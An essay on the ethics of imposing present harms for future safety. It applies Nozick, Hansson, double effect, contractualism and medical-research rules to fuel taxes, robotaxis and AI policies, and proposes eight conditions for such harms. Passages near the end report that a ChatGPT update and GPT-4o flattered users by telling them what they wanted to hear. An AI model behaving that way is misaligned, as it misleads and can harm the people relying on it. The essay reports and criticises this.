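Preventing a car from starting and pausing the training of AI models for six weeks are very different policies, but both raise the moral question of what entitles anyone to make people worse off now so that they, or others, will be safer later. Moral philosophers have given several answers, and doctors who experiment on people have long worked under rules for such trade-offs.

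### Adding up harms and benefits

Consequentialists think a harm is justified if it leads to a better overall outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, they usually choose the option with the highest expected value. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why this often works. Suppose 300 people a year would die on a region's roads if seat belts were compulsory and 400 if they were optional. Chance affects who dies in any one crash, but its effects largely even out over thousands of crashes, so a government that makes belts compulsory can be confident of saving about 100 lives a year.

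Expected value is a better guide to robotaxis, which make millions of trips, than to Bostrom's choice of when to launch superintelligence, which people make only once, so luck cannot even out. Suppose officials must choose between a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a one in ten chance of an accident that kills one. The first has fewer expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but Hansson sees no compelling reason to decide a single case that way. Officials can answer him by applying the same rule to many decisions, so that gains and losses balance over time. But no number of other decisions could balance a nuclear war or extinction.

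A second objection is that adding up harms can be unfair to one person. In Hansson's example, only one repairman can fix a gas leak in a chemical factory, and he has a 90 per cent chance of dying if he tries. The manager could instead release the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him. A consequentialist can reply that the neighbours are individuals too, although nobody knows yet which of them would die. This reply is strong, and it would be stronger if the repairman volunteered, because part of what troubles people about the example is that someone else decides for him.

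### Side constraints

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that sacrificing some members of society for the greater good can't be justified by comparing it to going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. The dental patient who suffers also benefits. Nozick says that a society consists only of separate people, so using one of them to help the others gives that person nothing in return.

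Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, objected that nobody has to believe in a "social entity" to think it worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer it. A defender of Nozick can agree and still deny that anyone may injure the one to spare the ten, because whether an outcome is better is a separate question from what people may do to bring it about. But Nagel's point shows that the separateness of persons cannot by itself settle what people may do.

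The dentist comparison fits some of the policies better than one would expect from Nozick's argument. The interlock annoyed the same drivers it was meant to protect, and a company that removes a companion chatbot mostly upsets the people it hopes to help. Nozick acknowledged that his argument against sacrificing one person for another needed further steps to rule out force used for someone's own good.

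He also thought that you use a person as a means if they would have refused to deal with you had they known your purpose, even if they benefited. A company that releases a chatbot partly to find its faults therefore uses its customers as a means if they would have stayed away had they known about that purpose.

Risk is the main difficulty for side constraints. If my right not to be killed forbids you to do anything that might kill me, you may not drive in my town. An exception for very small probabilities is hard to justify because, as Hansson reports, Nozick saw that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights offers no principled way to decide when a risk is too small to count.

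Engineers have a practical version of the same idea. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes that organisations using language models put a price on ordinary failures, such as a refund issued in error, and weigh them against the system's benefits. For severe failures, such as a dangerous clinical mistake, organisations would set a maximum probability that applies however large the benefits are, "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". Somebody still has to choose the maximum, since Nozick's theory does not provide one. The advantage is that the organisation has to choose it before knowing how much money the system will make.

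### Double effect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional doctrine of double effect permits an act that causes harm only if the act itself is good or neutral, the person intends only the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good effect is proportionate to the harm.

The prohibition concerns grave harms such as death, so it does not rule out a fuel tax, even though the tax works through the cost to drivers. Few people object when surgeons amputate limbs to save lives or dentists prod a tooth to find out where it hurts. The doctrine forbids killing people in a staged AI accident, but it can allow a tax or an interlock if the harm is proportionate and the government has looked for a milder option.

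A person who lets an AI accident happen, hoping it will serve as a warning, is harder to judge. He might say that he wants only the alarm and regrets the deaths, since his plan would work just as well if everyone somehow survived. But almost anyone who harms people for a purpose can describe that purpose narrowly enough to leave out the harm, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness.

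Warren Quinn's test is instead whether someone harms others by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose. Under this test, describing the intention narrowly does not help. When OpenAI released a chatbot to learn from its use, it did not need anyone to be hurt, but it did need people to use the model, and the harm reached them through that use. Quinn would not forbid the release for this reason, but he would require a larger benefit to justify it than if the victims had been bystanders.

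The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or loss themselves to reduce it. For a company, that might mean releasing a product later or to fewer customers.

### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann however many people had headaches.

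When nobody knows who will suffer, contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) describes a hypothetical virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of a full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

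On the ex post view, which judges by the losses of those actually harmed, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first vaccine. On the ex ante view, which judges by each child's prospects beforehand, we should choose the second. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Frick prefers the ex ante view because we could truthfully tell every family that we had done what was best for their child.

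Rüger replies with a story about a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of thick glass, leaving the people inside permanently disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, any of the hostages might be in the ordinary one. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let one person die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

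Frick limits how far ignorance can excuse a decision. In a related case, he thinks we may give children a risky vaccine without finding out which of them it will fail, provided the test would be too expensive. This limit does not help with the hostage case, but it matters for AI companies. A company cannot defend a release by pointing to the average user's good prospects if a cheap test would have shown that some users were in danger.

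The ex post view has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. When millions of people are involved, almost any useful activity will eventually kill somebody. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view but accepts that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk they face instead of by what anyone knows. On that proposal, Zeta's complaint would presumably be just as strong if she were in an opaque box, because she was always in the path of the bullet.

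The dispute matters less for self-driving cars than one might expect. In the hypothetical case, the car raises a region's deaths from 100 to 110 in its first year and saves 30 lives over six years. Immediate release makes someone who stays for all six years safer. It makes someone who moves away after the first year less safe, but by only a third as much, so on Frick's view the first person's complaint against waiting is stronger than the second's complaint against release. On the ex post view, somebody dies whether or not the company waits, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal and contractualists need another way to decide.

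The two views differ more about what should happen after a crash. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. One could sensibly use both, the ex ante view to judge whether a company may take a risk and the other to judge what it owes the people it hurt.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

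Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to somebody else is not enough, because that would let people exploit one another. But if every risk had to benefit the person who bore it, all traffic would have to stop, since I gain nothing from a stranger's driving.

People can exchange risks, however. You and I each accept the danger from the other's car. The risks can also differ in kind, as when we each live near a different factory that makes something the other uses. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. He adds that the system must be fair, because otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous jobs to workers who were barely better off than they would be outside society.

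One objection is that "a social system of risk-taking" could cover almost anything. An AI company might claim that a harmful chatbot is part of a system of innovation that eventually benefits everyone. But the rule requires reasons why a particular person should face the risk. A company that wants to test robotaxis on a street has to explain how a pedestrian there will benefit, and general progress is a poor answer if she is likely to be hurt before it arrives. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it doesn't specify how large a share of the benefits is fair.

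### What medical research requires

Doctors who test a new drug also expose people to harm so that others will be safer later. In the United States, their ethical principles come largely from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 after a series of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, for instance, researchers tracked syphilis in poor black men and kept effective treatment from them to avoid interrupting the study.

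The commission took seriously the old rule that a doctor should not injure one patient whatever the benefit to others, but it recognized that doctors can learn what is harmful only by exposing someone to the risk. It set three principles for such cases. Researchers must respect people's choices, which means telling volunteers about the risks and letting them withdraw at any time. They must minimize harm and maximize benefits. They must also share the burdens fairly, because poor patients on public wards had often been the test subjects for treatments that went mainly to private patients.

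A board independent of the researchers usually has to approve a study before it starts. Many drug trials also have a separate committee that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early, either because the drug is hurting people or because it works so well that withholding it from the other participants would be wrong.

The commission's definition of research covers part of what AI companies do. It defined research as activity meant to produce knowledge that others can use, whereas treatment is meant only to help the patient. It held that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. OpenAI and the makers of self-driving cars both defend early release partly by saying that they learn from it. By that argument, they are doing research on their customers and on passers-by, so they can hardly object in principle to someone else reviewing it first.

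The comparison with drug trials fails in several places. A drug trial has a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. A pedestrian cannot withdraw from a city's traffic the way a volunteer can withdraw from a trial. Most people use a chatbot because they want its help, so for them its release is more like ordinary treatment than an experiment. A fuel tax is not research, and nobody could run one that let drivers opt out.

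Researchers also know less about which dangers to look for in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A review board would have trouble judging a plan that left out most of the dangers. Finally, a committee can stop a trial after the first few deaths, which would be impossible in an experiment whose first failure killed everyone.

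### Eight conditions

These arguments and the practice of medical research support eight conditions for imposing or accepting a harm for the sake of later safety.

1. Evidence: there are good grounds, beyond the hopes of those in charge, for thinking that the harm will lead to the gain. Otherwise people suffer a real loss for a guess.
2. No milder means: no gentler policy would achieve about the same. Any harm beyond what the gain requires is simply waste.
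3. Proportion: the expected gain is clearly larger than the harm, after allowing for the chance that people will not respond or that opponents will end the policy.
4. Reversibility: those in charge can undo the policy and most of its harm if they turn out to be wrong.
5. A fair share: the people who bear the harm also share in the gain or receive compensation.
6. Openness: those people know about the harm, so that they can avoid it, object to it or claim for it.
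7. A stopping rule: those in charge say in advance what result would make them stop, since it is easy to explain bad results away later.
8. No profit: the person who decides does not gain from going ahead, or someone independent can refuse permission.

A stopping rule should not require proof of harm. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Five more people fall ill, but researchers cannot tell the increase from chance. As a rough guide, studies of disease reliably detect only increases of about a tenth or more. A chatbot that slightly worsened a common problem such as depression could hurt a very large number of people before anyone could prove it. Hansson argues that officials should act on weaker evidence than scientists need to establish a fact.

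The theories differ on which conditions are essential. Consequentialists require evidence, proportion and the absence of milder means, and value the other conditions because they prevent mistakes. Under double effect, proportion and the search for milder means are essential, and a grave harm must not be the means to the safety gain. Contractualists and Hansson care most about a fair share. They also require openness, because nobody can justify a policy to people while hiding it from them. For Nozick, none of the eight conditions can replace consent, though openness makes consent possible, and he discussed compensation as a substitute in some cases.

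None of these theories treats a stopping rule or a disinterested decision-maker as essential in itself. Both conditions come from experience with doctors and officials who believed in their own projects.

The list omits consent because hardly any public policy could obtain it from everyone. But where a harm is grave and avoidable, as in a deliberately fatal accident, meeting the eight conditions would not make up for the lack of consent.

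### The cases against the conditions

The table shows how far each policy met the conditions, judged by what those in charge knew and did at the time. France and Canada have separate rows because only Canada returned most of the money to households.

| Policy | Evidence | No milder means | Proportion | Reversible | Fair share | Openness | Stopping rule | No profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
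| Seat-belt interlock | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| French fuel tax | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Canadian carbon charge | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
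| Italy's block of ChatGPT | Partly | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of companion chatbots | No | No | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| AI failures allowed as warnings | No | No | Disputed | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Slower frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Disputed |

Proportion is disputed in six rows, for different reasons. Researchers could settle it for companion chatbots by following users for a year after a removal. For the fuel taxes, it depends on whether other countries act too. In the Italian case, it depends on a moral judgement about how serious it is to train a model on people's data without telling them. For the last two rows, it depends entirely on the chance of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can measure before the decision.

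When proportion is this uncertain, reversibility matters more. A company that delays a model by six weeks and finds the delay was a mistake can resume training. Some patients may have lost a treatment, which is why the entry is only "partly", but the loss stops growing. Someone who allows a fatal accident and finds that governments respond by racing ahead cannot undo the deaths or the race. Doubt about the size of the danger is a much stronger objection to allowing failures than to a short delay.

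Whether Waymo shares the burden fairly depends on whether its cars make pedestrians safer. The company's own figures indicate that even people who never ride in its cars are safer, which would make the entry "yes", but the independent study could not confirm those figures.

People who are already dying have the strongest complaint against slowing AI down, because the delay harms them and they will not live to benefit from the added safety. Under Hansson's rule, society would have to offer them something else in return. A government could, for instance, pay for more medical research with existing models while the newest ones are held back. That would not help everyone, but it would make the delay easier to defend as fair.

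The last column gives some grounds for suspicion. The French state did not profit from its tax as a company would, but billions of euros went into its general budget, so drivers had some reason to wonder what the tax was for. AI companies usually lose money by pausing, so a safety argument for a pause is more believable than one for a release. Suspicion is more warranted when they ask for rules that would bind their competitors, and the best safeguard is outside evaluators with real powers. A campaigner who favored allowing failures would earn nothing from an accident, but an AI company that skipped safety work and called the result a useful warning would save money.

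It is disputed whether milder means would have worked in Italy's case. A shorter block might have worked as well, though OpenAI's later record gives some reason to doubt that a deadline without a block would have.

### What people objected to

The size of the harm explains little of the opposition. French protesters occupied roundabouts over a planned rise in fuel tax of about 3 cents a litre, while human drivers kill more than 35,000 Americans a year without provoking a movement to ban them. Size matters more among people affected by the same policy. For example, the users most attached to a companion chatbot seem to have suffered most when they lost it.

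People objected more when they could see the harm, as drivers could with the interlock and the fuel taxes. By contrast, the loudest opponents of an AI slowdown talk about China and competition, not about the patients it might harm. But visible harm alone does not defeat a policy, as Sweden's long-lived carbon tax shows.

Many of the angriest reactions came when people lost something they already had, such as a car that would start with the seat belt unfastened, a Replika chatbot that flirted, or GPT-4o. An unreleased model has no users to defend it, so delaying a product may be politically easier than withdrawing one. This is a reason to look for faults before people grow attached.

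Coercion by itself mattered less than critics of the interlock claimed. Americans later accepted laws that fined them for not wearing a belt, and the French survey found more support for regulations than for taxes. People seem to mind compulsion most when it also punishes those who obey. The interlock stranded drivers who had buckled up, and Luka took a paid feature away from adults to protect children.

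Unfair distribution made the French tax harder to defend, but a fairer distribution was not enough to save the Canadian one. Distrust can defeat a fairly designed policy, and it is sometimes rational. Hansson points out that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that for everyone else the chance of such a mistake may be the largest part of the risk. He also notes that the two sides in arguments about nuclear power often address different questions, since supporters stress how small the risk is while opponents question whether anyone should be taking it. Similarly, Waymo's statistics show how many people get hurt, but a pedestrian who wants to know who gave the company permission cannot learn that from them.

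Opposition improved safety when people complained about the same fault that made the product dangerous. OpenAI made ChatGPT safer by removing the flattery that users disliked in its April 2025 update. But giving way to complaints about a safety measure itself usually removes the protection. Congress could have ordered carmakers to fix the faults in seat-belt interlocks, but it barred regulators from requiring the devices at all. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it pleased subscribers but also gave them back a model with a record of telling people what they wanted to hear.

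A partial concession can sometimes save most of a policy. Luka restored the old Replika only for existing users, and Sweden cut its fuel taxes only until a fixed date. The French government had no such concession ready in 2018 and gave up its planned fuel tax increases altogether.
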